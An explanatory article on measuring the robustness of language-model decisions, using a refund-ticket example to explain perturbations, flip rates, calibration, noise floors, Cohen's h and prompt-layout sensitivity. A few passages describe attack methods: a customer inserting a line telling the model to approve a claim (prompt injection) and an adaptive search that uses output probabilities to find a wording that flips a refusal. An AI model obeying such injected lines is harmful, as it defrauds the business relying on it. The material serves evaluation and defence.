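# Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Models on Classification and Decision Tasks

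## What does it mean for a language model's decision to be robust?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies now use these models to make decisions, such as how to sort mail, which patients are most urgent, and whether to approve a payment. A model's decision is robust if it stays correct after a change that doesn't affect the right answer, such as a spelling mistake or different wording. Researchers test this by making such changes and counting how many correct decisions stay correct. Most of their methods come from older work on image and text classifiers.

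Suppose an online shop uses a model to handle refund tickets. Each request to the model contains a standing instruction and a ticket. The instruction is to approve a refund if the item arrived damaged and the customer wrote within 30 days of delivery, pass the ticket to a person if the facts are unclear, and refuse the refund otherwise. In one ticket, a customer writes on 14 March that her kettle arrived on 2 March with a crack in the base, and asks for a refund. This ticket is the *case* that the model must judge, and the correct decision is to approve the refund. The model's *clean accuracy* is the percentage of unaltered tickets it decides correctly. If the shop has 1,000 such tickets with known correct decisions and the model gets 920 right, its clean accuracy is 92%.

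A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the request or the case, made to test whether the decision changes. A tester might misspell "kettle", rephrase the instruction, or add that the customer bought the kettle for her sister's birthday. These changes are *answer-preserving*, meaning the correct decision is still "approve", because none of them affects what the shop owes her. Moving the date of her message to 20 May changes the correct decision to "refuse", because she would then be too late. A *flip* is a change in the model's decision between two versions. If adding the birthday sentence flips the decision from "approve" to "refuse", the model has made a mistake. The same flip is correct after the date change, when it would be a mistake to keep approving.

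A count of flips means little until someone has established which changes preserve the correct answer, and that can be hard. For example, adding that the sister has used the kettle every day since may make a careful reader wonder when the crack appeared. Stability alone is not enough either, since a model that refuses every ticket never changes its decision. Many tests therefore take the cases that the model decided correctly and measure how many it still gets right after the change.

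### The average case and the worst case

Most customers who mistype or ramble are not trying to manipulate the model. To measure average-case robustness, a tester samples perturbations that resemble this ordinary traffic and reports the average result. Worst-case robustness concerns the most damaging change an opponent can find that leaves the correct answer the same. For example, a customer whose claim the shop should refuse might keep rewriting it until the model approves it.

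Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly on the same tickets. Suppose each ticket has twenty harmless rewordings, exactly one of which produces a wrong decision. The model is right on 95% of the rewordings, but an opponent who can find the bad one can make it wrong on every ticket. Measured gaps can also be large. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers on a new kind of commercial model, cites an experiment in which a neutral addition to the input redirected 2.2% of one model's correct decisions, while optimised additions redirected 61.4%.

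Which figure matters depends on who writes the cases and what they stand to gain. A hospital that sorts its own nurses' notes has little reason to fear that someone will try to fool the model, but a shop that pays out money has good reason to. Finding a damaging change proves that it exists, but a poor search can miss such changes, so measured worst-case damage is best read as a lower bound.

### Accuracy, calibration and refusal

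Two models might each decide 900 of 1,000 clean tickets correctly, but after typos are added, one might get 20 of those 900 wrong and the other 200. Their clean accuracy would be the same despite this difference in robustness. Equal accuracy doesn't even mean that decisions match on unaltered cases. Tang and Zheng point to a study of contract clauses in which overall scores were equal but individual decisions differed.

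Calibration is also distinct from robustness. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated probability, compares each group's average probability with its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured it for a commercial model on 22 datasets of multiple-option questions. The median error was 0.028, or about three percentage points, but it reached 0.279 on one dataset with noisy emotion labels. Calibration error is measured over a whole collection of unaltered cases, so even a low value doesn't show what happens when someone adds a sentence to a single ticket. The addition might well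 produce a confident refusal. Conversely, a model may hold its decisions steady while exaggerating its certainty about all of them.

The robustness of a decision is a separate subject from robustness as the word is used in much public discussion, where a "robust" language model is one that refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon, however cleverly the user phrases them. In the kettle example, "refuse" is an ordinary business outcome that is sometimes correct and sometimes not, and nobody has asked for anything dangerous. The two subjects overlap in prompt injection, where a customer adds a line to the ticket telling the model to approve the claim. The line contains nothing harmful, but it is meant to change the decision, so it counts as a perturbation of the case.

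### From images to prompts

The modern study of worst cases began with images. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. If every pixel changes only slightly, the image almost certainly still shows the same thing, but a small change to text can alter its meaning, as when "not" is mistyped as "now". Researchers who later attacked text classifiers with misspellings, synonyms and distracting sentences therefore had to argue separately that the meaning was unchanged, or ask human readers.

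CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, borrows from software testing and has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with obvious answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding an insult should not make the predicted sentiment of the complaint more positive. The birthday sentence is an invariance test, and the late date is a directional one. Invariance tests are easy to produce in bulk because nobody has to label the cases. The tester only has to believe that the answer should not change, and a template can then generate thousands of examples. However, a model that gives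 the same wrong answer both times passes. Ribeiro and colleagues still found failures in commercial sentiment-analysis products that had done well on the usual benchmarks.

From 2023 the same ideas moved to prompted language models, where the instruction itself became something to perturb, as in the benchmark PromptRobust.

### Three ways to get a decision out of a language model

A conventional classifier has its labels built in. A language model produces text, and a developer who wants a decision has to extract one.

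The obvious way to get a decision from a model is to ask for the label. The model may write "approve", which the shop's software can read directly, but it may also write "I would approve this, provided that...". The software then has to interpret the reply and check that it fits the expected format, as TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) explains. Constrained decoding removes this formatting problem by blocking every output outside a permitted set, but Tang and Zheng warn that such restrictions can alter the model's probabilities and hurt performance on tasks that benefit from written intermediate steps.

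A second way is to compare probabilities without having the model write an answer. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Deußer and colleagues scored two open models this way. They gave each option a one-token code (A, B, C), told the model to reply with only the code, read off the codes' probabilities, and rescaled them to sum to one. For the kettle, suppose A ("approve") has 0.76, B ("refuse") 0.15 and C ("pass to a person") 0.04, with the other 0.05 spread over other tokens. Dividing by 0.95 gives 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. In their tests, the rescaling discarded very little, since the median share of probability on valid codes was 0.997 for one model and 1.000 for the other.

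This method has weaknesses that directly affect robustness. Tang and Zheng cite earlier findings that the probabilities can shift with the wording and order of the options, and that the most probable first token can differ from the answer the model would have written out. The same model may therefore give different decisions on the same ticket depending on how the developer reads its output.

The third way is a *decision model*, which returns only a choice, a score or a probability and never any free text.

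### Jev and its competitors

TypeSafe AI, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng, opened early access to a decision model named Jev on 15 September 2026. The company calls Jev a "System One" model. Kumari (2026) explains in *What is Jev?* that the term comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgment and slow deliberation.

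A developer sends Jev a "state", here the ticket with the order data, and one or more typed questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types. *Choice* selects from options such as approve, refuse or pass on. *Score* places the case on a rubric, such as from calm to furious. *Noul* gives the probability that a statement is true, for example that the customer reports damage on arrival. Jev evaluates all the questions in parallel and in isolation. TypeSafe advises developers to keep each question narrow and combine the answers in their own code, so the shop would do better to ask separately about the damage and the deadline than to ask whether the refund is justified.

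Most of the speed and cost figures for Jev come from TypeSafe, the company behind it. According to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, TypeSafe claims that Jev is up to 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than leading general models, with response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens. Deußer and colleagues measured an average of 0.36 seconds per request and paid $9.15 for 346,009 requests. Their results support the quoted price and response times, but not the claimed advantages over other models, which depend on the model and task used for comparison.

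Competitors followed within weeks. In October, OpenAI opened a Decisions API to developers, with three similar question types. Snowflake announced a decision model that database users can run on whole tables of tickets. Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 from an open model with 9 billion parameters and claims it has the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks, but Smith (2026) notes in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that independent validation remains limited.

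It is unclear how much of this is new apart from the packaging. TypeSafe describes a new architecture and training method for Jev but has not published the details of either. Among open models, Tang and Zheng found no sign that a purpose-built decision output is more accurate than plain option probabilities from a comparable model. If it is not, decision models should share the known sensitivities of option probabilities. Tang and Zheng interpret one reported failure of Jev, a dependence on the names of the options, as an example of this, though their evidence covers only the first nine days after the release. Decision models also give no reasons for their answers, as *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, so a shop that wants to know why Jev refused a refund can do little except alter the ticket and see how the answer changes.

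### The confidence gate

Developers usually pair such a model with a *confidence gate*, a rule that carries out decisions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. The gate is part of the shop's own software, so the developer decides how to use the confidence score Jev outputs. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* cites a starting point from TypeSafe, with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5.

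The confidence for a Choice question is (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options and p is the highest probability, according to the formula that Deußer and colleagues take from Jev's documentation. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The kettle ticket's highest probability of 0.80 among three options gives a confidence of (2.4 − 1) / 2 = 0.70. With a threshold of 0.85, that ticket goes to a person, and it would need a probability of 0.90 to pass.

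There is good evidence that gating helps on unaltered cases. Deußer and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries with 77 possible intents, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3%. On the noisy emotion dataset it rose from 58.5% to 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the answers they kept were still wrong. Tang and Zheng report that in one study confidence was much less informative on adversarial inputs, where a shop would need it most.

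With a gate, a small change to the input can also alter the outcome without flipping the model's choice. If a typo lowers the confidence from 0.91 to 0.84, the model still chooses "approve", but the customer now waits for a person instead of getting her money at once. A test that records only the model's choice would miss this change.

### Asking again

Everything so far compares two versions of a question. A tester can also ask the model the question again, and there are three different ways to do this.

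A *rerun* sends the same request in a fresh session. Because the request is unchanged, any flip comes from the system itself, for example from the random choice of words when a model writes its answer. Decision models can flip too. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which 4 of 510 labels from Jev changed when identical requests were repeated.

A *follow-up* is a further message in the same conversation, such as "Are you sure?". The model's input now includes its first answer and a hint of doubt, but no new fact about the kettle. A flip may correct an error or abandon a correct decision. Jev keeps no memory between requests, so a developer would have to write the earlier answer into the state to test a follow-up.

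In an *adaptive search*, an opponent queries the model repeatedly and chooses each new attempt based on the earlier answers. Suppose a customer submits a claim that the shop should refuse. He learns little from each failure if he sees only "refuse", but if he also sees the probability of "refuse" drop from 0.95 to 0.80 after he adds a certain phrase, he knows to build on that phrase long before the decision flips. Fifty steps of such a search might find the one wording that gets him paid, whereas fifty reruns of his unchanged ticket would estimate how often chance alone changes the decision.

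## How is robustness turned into a number?

For example, the model decides 100 of the shop's refund tickets, each with a known correct decision, and gets 80 right. The shop then rewords its instruction without changing the policy and sends the same tickets again. This time, 8 of the 80 correct decisions become wrong, and 4 of the 20 wrong ones become correct. Each ticket now falls into one of four groups.

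| | Right after the rewording | Wrong after the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | a = 72 | b = 8 |
| Wrong before | c = 4 | d = 16 |

Researchers compute most measures of robustness from these four counts. In the formulas below, n is the number of tickets (100), p₁ is the accuracy before the rewording (0.80), and p₂ is the accuracy after it (0.76).

| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Result |
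|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under perturbation | How many altered cases does the model get right? | (a + c) / n | 76% |
| Absolute drop | How much accuracy does the model lose overall? | (b − c) / n | 4 points |
| Relative drop | What share of its original accuracy does it lose? | (b − c) / (a + b) | 5% |
| Flip rate, right or wrong | How many cases switch between right and wrong? | (b + c) / n | 12% |
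| Attack success rate | How many correct decisions does the change spoil? | b / (a + b) | 10% |
| Cohen's h | How far apart are the two accuracies, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%? | 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ | −0.10 |

The attack success rate leaves out the 20 tickets that were wrong before the attack, because it counts only correct decisions that become wrong. The flip rate covers all 100 tickets and counts every changed decision, whether or not the change made it wrong.

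This flip rate can still miss changes from one wrong answer to another. The shop has three options, so a ticket that stays wrong may have moved from "refuse" to "pass to a person". If 3 of the 16 did so, 15% of all decisions changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) left such changes out, partly because users may care less about them. On multiple-choice tasks, they found that including them would raise their flip counts by roughly 20% to 40%.

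### Why a small drop can hide many flips

The absolute drop subtracts the gains from the losses. If 8 tickets had become correct instead of 4, the drop would be zero, even though 16 customers would have gotten a different result.

Dutta and colleagues found this pattern in models compressed by rounding their stored numbers to save memory. They tried six compression schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but five of the six schemes switched many answers between right and wrong, up to 13.6% of all answers.

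Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though the model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer is fixed only if it changes to the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two leading options. Margins are smaller on average where the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In one compressed version of the model Llama2-70b, 5.0% of the correct answers to an exam-style benchmark changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Similarly, 10% of the right decisions on the refund tickets became wrong, and 20% of the wrong ones became right.

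The net drop is a fair measure for a business that cares only about its total number of errors. It is a poor measure when an opponent can choose the wording, because the opponent would reword only the eight tickets where this works and leave the other four alone. A low flip rate can also mislead, because a case that gets the same wrong answer under every wording never flips (*One Bias Score, Two Factors*, 2026). Only experiments can show whether accurate models also tend to be more robust.

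### Five rewordings instead of one

Now suppose a tester tries five rewordings, and each turns 8 of the 80 correct decisions wrong. There are two ways to report the attack success rate:

- per variant: (b₁ + … + b₅) / (5 × 80), the average over the rewordings, which is 10%;
- per case: U / 80, where U is the number of originally correct tickets that at least one rewording turns wrong.

The per-case rate depends on whether the rewordings flip the decisions on the same tickets. If all five flip the same 8, the rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If no two flip the same ticket, it is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the flips are independent, a ticket's decision stays correct under all five with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the rate is 41%. In general, if each of k variants flips a share q of the correct decisions, the per-case rate is at least q and at most k × q or 100%, whichever is smaller. If the flips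 are independent, it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The per-case rate therefore tends to rise with the number of rewordings tested. If each of twenty independent rewordings had a 10% chance of flipping a correct decision, 88% of correct decisions would flip at least once, even though the model is no worse. The same arithmetic applies to pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds in all k reruns.

*Worst-case accuracy* over a set of variants is the share of cases that the model gets right in the original and in every variant, here (80 − U) / 100. It is 72% if the rewordings all spoil the same tickets, about 47% if they spoil tickets independently, and 40% if no two spoil the same ticket. The accuracy under each single rewording could be 76% in all three situations. Tickets with small margins are easy to flip in many ways, so real rewordings probably overlap more than independent ones would. Measuring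 the overlap requires the results for individual tickets.

### Cohen's h and the argument for thresholds

In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues argued that the relative drop is a bad fit for harmless changes such as typos and paraphrases. They examined a version that Zhu and colleagues defined in 2023. For each case, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the average score on the variants to the score on the original.

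This version treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%. It is also undefined when the model gets the original wrong and a variant right, because the formula divides by zero. In the refund example, the four tickets that improve would be left out of the calculation. The average over the remaining 96 is 8 / 96, or 8.3%, while the drop calculated from the totals is 5%.

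Cohen's h, an effect size for comparing two proportions, has neither problem. Swapping the two accuracies only reverses its sign. Its arcsine formula gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, where they are easier to detect statistically. A fall from 100% to 80% has an effect size of about 0.93, compared with 0.44 for a fall from 80% to 60%.

Ackerman and colleagues compute h for each case and its variants, divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, and average it over the cases, once with its sign and once as an absolute value. When each ticket has only one rewording and each decision is either right or wrong, a ticket can only score −1, 0 or 1. The refund tickets average −0.04 with the sign and 0.12 without it. These are the net drop and the flip rate again, so the metric adds information only when each case has several variants.

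Their main argument for h is that it has conventional thresholds. An effect is very small from 0.01, small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8. A tester can decide beforehand that a "small" effect is too much, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below 0.2. The relative drop has no agreed thresholds. A p-value cannot replace these thresholds because, with enough cases, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, while an effect size does not grow with the sample.

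In a test of seven models on three datasets, only one signed average was large enough to count as more than very small, but most of the unsigned averages were. The models' results had moved in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the signed averages.

However, the thresholds are rules of thumb from general statistics and don't reflect how much harm a mistake does. In the refund example, h is "very small" even though the rewording made one in ten correct decisions wrong. That might be acceptable for sorting newsletters but not for paying out money. Setting a limit in advance is a good idea, but the harm an error would do is a better basis for it than Cohen's labels.

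### When the probabilities move but the decision stays

Suppose a typo changes the model's probabilities for the kettle ticket from 0.80 for "approve", 0.16 for "refuse" and 0.04 for "pass to a person" to 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. The decision is still "approve", so none of the measures so far detects the change.

The *stability of the output distribution* captures this movement. A common way to measure it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m, it is

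½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m),

where the sums run over the options. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. For the kettle it is 0.08, which gives a stability of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

A decision can stay the same after a large change in the probabilities and flip after a tiny one. If the probabilities of two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the decision flips although the divergence is only about 0.0003. Over many cases, divergence and flips do tend to rise together. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between flips and a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on their exam-style benchmark. But the rate of flips at a given divergence varies. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed configurations, reports that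 the same divergence meant fewer changed decisions on maths problems than on ordinary text.

### Worst-case risk and stability

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the formal difference between resisting an attack and being stable. Resistance to attack is

1 − the largest risk over all admissible attacks,

where the risk of an attack is its probability of success multiplied by the severity of the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stability concerns small changes to the input. For decisions, Maloyan defines R_class as the share of cases in which no small change flips the decision. For written answers, R_stab takes the largest divergence that any small change causes in each case, scales it to between 0 and 1, and subtracts the average from 1. The divergence is itself an average over the tokens of a fixed reference answer.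 Choosing another reference answer can change the result, so Maloyan insists on one protocol when comparing models.

A model that refuses every refund has a perfect R_class of 1. Risk, in contrast, counts only unwanted outcomes, weighted by harm. It can also include large attacks, such as a paragraph of false instructions in the ticket.

R_class counts a case as unstable if even one change is damaging, so despite its name it is not an average-case measure. Risk depends on what the tester counts as an attack. If each of the five rewordings is a separate attack, the most damaging one makes 10% of the correct decisions wrong. A single attack that can choose the most damaging rewording for each ticket can make up to 50% wrong.

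For attacks that make only small changes, Maloyan proves that the average success rate V is at most 1 − R_class. When success means changing the decision, this holds because such an attack can succeed only on a case that some small change can flip. For larger changes, the thesis gives only an approximate relation between V and R_class, which a tester has to fit to data.

The guarantee is hard to use because a search that misses damaging changes makes R_class look higher than it is. A tester who finds flips in 30% of cases knows only that R_class is at most 70%.

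### The noise floor

Some of the 12 switches in the refund example might have happened without any rewording. The *noise floor* is the flip rate when a tester sends identical requests again. If 3 of the 100 tickets switch between right and wrong on a rerun, the flip rate with rewording is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points above the noise floor. With several reruns, the tester computes for each ticket how often the rewording changes the result, subtracts how often two reruns disagree, and averages the differences over all tickets.

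In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured how much a small open model's answers to 3,380 questions vary when the questions stay the same and random word choice is turned off. Restarting the system changed 24.56% of the written answers and switched 1.38% of the results between right and wrong. Sending the questions in a different order switched 1.72%. The computer processes requests in batches, and rounding differs slightly depending on which requests share a batch.

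Rane used the floor in the same calculation to judge technical settings instead of rewordings. Seven settings would leave every answer unchanged if the computer's arithmetic were exact. In practice, they each changed between 1.47% and 1.78% of answers, about as many as the reordering did. Without the floor, a tester might have blamed the settings for these changes. Storing the model's intermediate results less precisely changed 3.36% of answers, which is 1.65 points above the reordering floor, with a lower confidence limit of 1.19 points. Accuracy barely moved, since 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong.

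A floor from a single pair of runs is unreliable. Rane's three restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions, depending on which two were compared, and a check based on one pair rejected an unchanged system. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs.

Comparisons with the noise floor also need both figures to be on the same scale. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required a correct call to a software function. Over ten reruns, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks switched between right and wrong at least once. They report that harmless rewordings caused 11 to 58 times as much spread as reruns, while average accuracy hardly changed. These multiples look too large, because the rerun figure appears to describe the scores of whole runs, whereas the rewording figure describes differences on single tasks, which vary far more.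 Squaring the single-task spread gives the approximate share of results that differ between two wordings, which is about 1.0%, 2.6% and 3.6% for the three models. Rewording may well matter more than rerunning in this test, but it is unlikely to matter 58 times as much.

Subtracting the floor can also hide a change in the model's behavior. Suppose the model approves a ticket in 50% of reruns with the original wording and in 90% after a rewording. Two answers to the original disagree 50% of the time, and so do an answer to the original and one to the reworded version (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). The excess is zero, although approval has become far more likely.

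Comparing whole sets of answers avoids this. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test that does this for written replies. The tester collects several replies to the original request and several to the altered one, then scores how similar each pair of replies is in meaning. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the scores for pairs of original replies and the scores for pairs with one reply from each group. The tester then shuffles the replies between the two groups many times to see whether chance could explain the result. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a divergence at least as large as the real one. For a decision model, the tester could skip the similarity scores and compare how often each option appears.

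### Is the difference larger than chance?

Because the same tickets appear before and after the rewording, the tester should compare them in pairs. McNemar's test uses only the tickets that switched to assess whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. With 8 losses and 4 gains, the exact p-value is 0.39, so the 4-point drop could easily be due to chance.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain the drop is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference in score for each case and computing

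standard error = √(variance of the differences / n).

For the refund tickets, this gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from −2.8 to 10.8 points. Treating the two rounds as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 5.9 points. With 1,000 tickets and the same proportions, the paired interval would run from 1.9 to 6.1 points, which excludes zero.

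McNemar's test cannot show whether a model is stable. For Rane's 63 gains and 61 losses it gives a p-value of 0.93, although the flip rate was about twice the floor. A claim about flips needs a test of how far the flip rate exceeds the floor. If the 3 refund tickets that switched on the rerun are among the 12 that switched after the rewording, the interval for the 9-point excess is roughly 3.4 to 14.6. The same 100 tickets are too few to show that the rewording lowers accuracy, but they suggest that it changes decisions. More reruns would give a more reliable estimate of the floor and make this conclusion firmer.

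More reruns and more tickets reduce different kinds of uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over reruns reduces prediction noise, but a shop that wants to know how a model will do on next month's tickets also needs enough different tickets. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between models is about 11 points with an unpaired comparison, and between 2 and 4 points with pairing and averaging combined.

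Rewording each of 100 tickets five ways produces 500 decisions, but they are not independent, because a fragile ticket may fail in several versions. Miller found that treating translations of the same maths problems into several languages as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, when the correct figure was 1.62. A common remedy is a bootstrap over cases. The tester draws tickets at random with replacement, keeps all versions of each ticket together, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Ackerman and colleagues use this method, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies it to paraphrased questions.

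### Why rates from different papers rarely match

From the first 100 tickets alone, one paper could report a 4-point drop in accuracy, another a 5% relative drop, and a third a 12% flip rate. Spoiled decisions are 10% of the originally correct ones but 8% of all tickets, and a paper might call either figure its attack success rate.

Different measures of consistency can also give different scores for the same answers. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), describes one measure that takes the share of answer pairs that agree and another that takes the share of the most common answer. If a model approves a ticket in five wordings and refuses it in a sixth, 10 of the 15 possible pairs agree, so the first measure gives 67%, while the second gives 83%. Kumar and Mishra say the lack of standard definitions makes it harder to compare studies.

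Figures computed with the same formula may not be comparable, because one tester may change a single letter and another may rewrite half the ticket. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore computes a separate flip rate for each strength of change, dividing the number of cases that flip at that strength by the number tested at it. The number of variants matters just as much, since the same model may have a per-case rate of 10% after one rewording and 41% after five. If a paper publishes the result for every case and every variant, along with reruns of the unaltered requests, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

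## Does the wording or layout of the request change the decision?

The shop writes its refund instruction once and sends it with every ticket, so a poor choice of words there can affect thousands of refunds, while a typo in one customer's message can affect only that customer's. To measure this effect, researchers keep the cases fixed and change the wording and punctuation around them, the list of options, and any solved examples that the developer includes.

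### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this kind. It altered the instruction using seven methods that earlier researchers had designed for altering the case.

| Level | Change to the instruction | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos, such as "Qetermine" for "Determine" (two methods) | 17% and 21% |
| Word | Synonyms and other words that fit the context (two methods) | 31% and 33% |
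| Sentence | An irrelevant ending, either a random string or a phrase such as "and true is true" | 12% and 11% |
| Meaning | Instructions written in six other languages, then translated into English | 22% |

A relative drop of 33% would reduce the accuracy of the shop's model from 92% to about 62%. Nine of the 13 datasets require a label or a multiple-choice answer, such as whether a film review is positive. The other four cover reading comprehension, translation and maths.

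On average, Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, lost 69% of its performance, ChatGPT lost 18%, and GPT-4 lost 8%. The GPT-4 figure is hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues tested that model only with instructions they had optimised against ChatGPT, and such instructions usually lowered performance much less on other models.

The drops also overstate the effect of an ordinary user mistake, because the methods search for changes that lower performance. Producing one altered instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, although *PromptRobust* presents these instructions as imitations of mistakes that users might make.

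Typos seem to matter less than word changes in later models too. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited the instructions and questions of a multiple-choice exam given to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing words generally reduced accuracy more than misspelling them. They suggest that models now handle most misspellings, whereas a replacement word can subtly change the meaning. If so, some of the lost accuracy comes from edits that changed the correct answer. They also searched for edits that would make one model answer incorrectly while the other two stayed correct, and found enough to change the models' ranking.

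The effect of an edit also depends on which part of the prompt it changes. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) separately attacked different parts of prompts, including the role assigned to the model, the task, the output format and the examples. The attacks' success rates differed between parts across five models, including GPT-4o. A test that rewords only the shop's refund rule may therefore miss a weakness in the output format instructions.

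### Punctuation and layout

Developers have to choose a prompt's layout as well as its words, such as whether to use colons or dashes, capitals or lower case, and (A) or [I] to label options. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a formal grammar that generates such layouts and tests them on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It measures the *spread*, the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst.

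With just ten random layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and several tasks had a spread of more than 70 points. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5 was steadier, with a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 layouts, but the spread reached 56 points on one task.

Sclar and colleagues found no layout that suited every model. They compared the versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model beat the other by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the losing model would win by at least 2 points under a different layout. Developers also could not reliably improve a layout through a series of small changes. Over two successive changes, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what random shuffling would produce.

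### Is the fault in the model or in the scoring?

All of those models date from 2023 or earlier. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found much less variation in some newer models and argued that the scoring had caused much of the variation in older studies.

Hua and colleagues gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates, which differed in wording and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. Conventional scoring of multiple-choice questions treats the option to which the model assigns the highest likelihood as its answer. As an alternative, they let each model write its reply freely, then asked a second model whether the reply matched the correct answer.

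In tests by Hua and colleagues, the scoring method strongly affected how much accuracy varied between prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the replies, the standard deviation was half a point. GPT-4.1-mini, tested only with the judge, averaged 96.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Human readers largely agreed with the judge, so the judge's leniency doesn't explain the smaller variation. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artefact of how models are evaluated.

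Sclar and colleagues' results suggest that layout can change a model's decision as well as the phrasing of its answer. They scored their models both by matching the start of the written answer and by ranking the valid options by probability. A single small change of layout moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of trials under matching and in 11% under ranking. Ranking always produces a valid option, so unexpected phrasing can't explain the changes under that method. Hua and colleagues would reply that ranking is unreliable too, since a similar method made Gemma-2 look erratic.

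The other finding comes from their own human check, in which readers marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness changed with the template at least once, and on a set of very hard science questions the figure was 48%. Some of those changes may be noise that would also appear if the same prompt were rerun. Still, Gemma-2's average on the school questions barely moved even though 14% of the sampled questions switched between correct and incorrect, so here too a steady average hid changes in individual answers.

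The disagreement comes from different definitions of the model's answer, and in classification the developer sets that definition by choosing how to read the output. If the shop's software takes the option with the highest probability, that option is the decision, and a customer can be refused a refund even if the same model would have written "approve". If the software reads written labels, a correct reply in an unexpected form is still a failure for the customer, but the shop can fix it with a better parser. A judge like Hua and colleagues' can't be used on live requests because it has to be given the correct answer. The robustness test should therefore use the same method of reading answers as the finished product.

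### The order of the options

Suppose the shop gives the model only two options, "A: approve" and "B: refuse". Swapping the actions, so that A means "refuse", should not change the decision on the kettle. In early tests, swaps like this often did change language models' decisions. One explanation is that a model tends to choose the option in a certain position, such as the first in the list. Another is that it gives the token "A" a high probability whichever action the letter labels. In 2024, Chujie Zheng and colleagues traced most of the effect in the models of that time to the letters.

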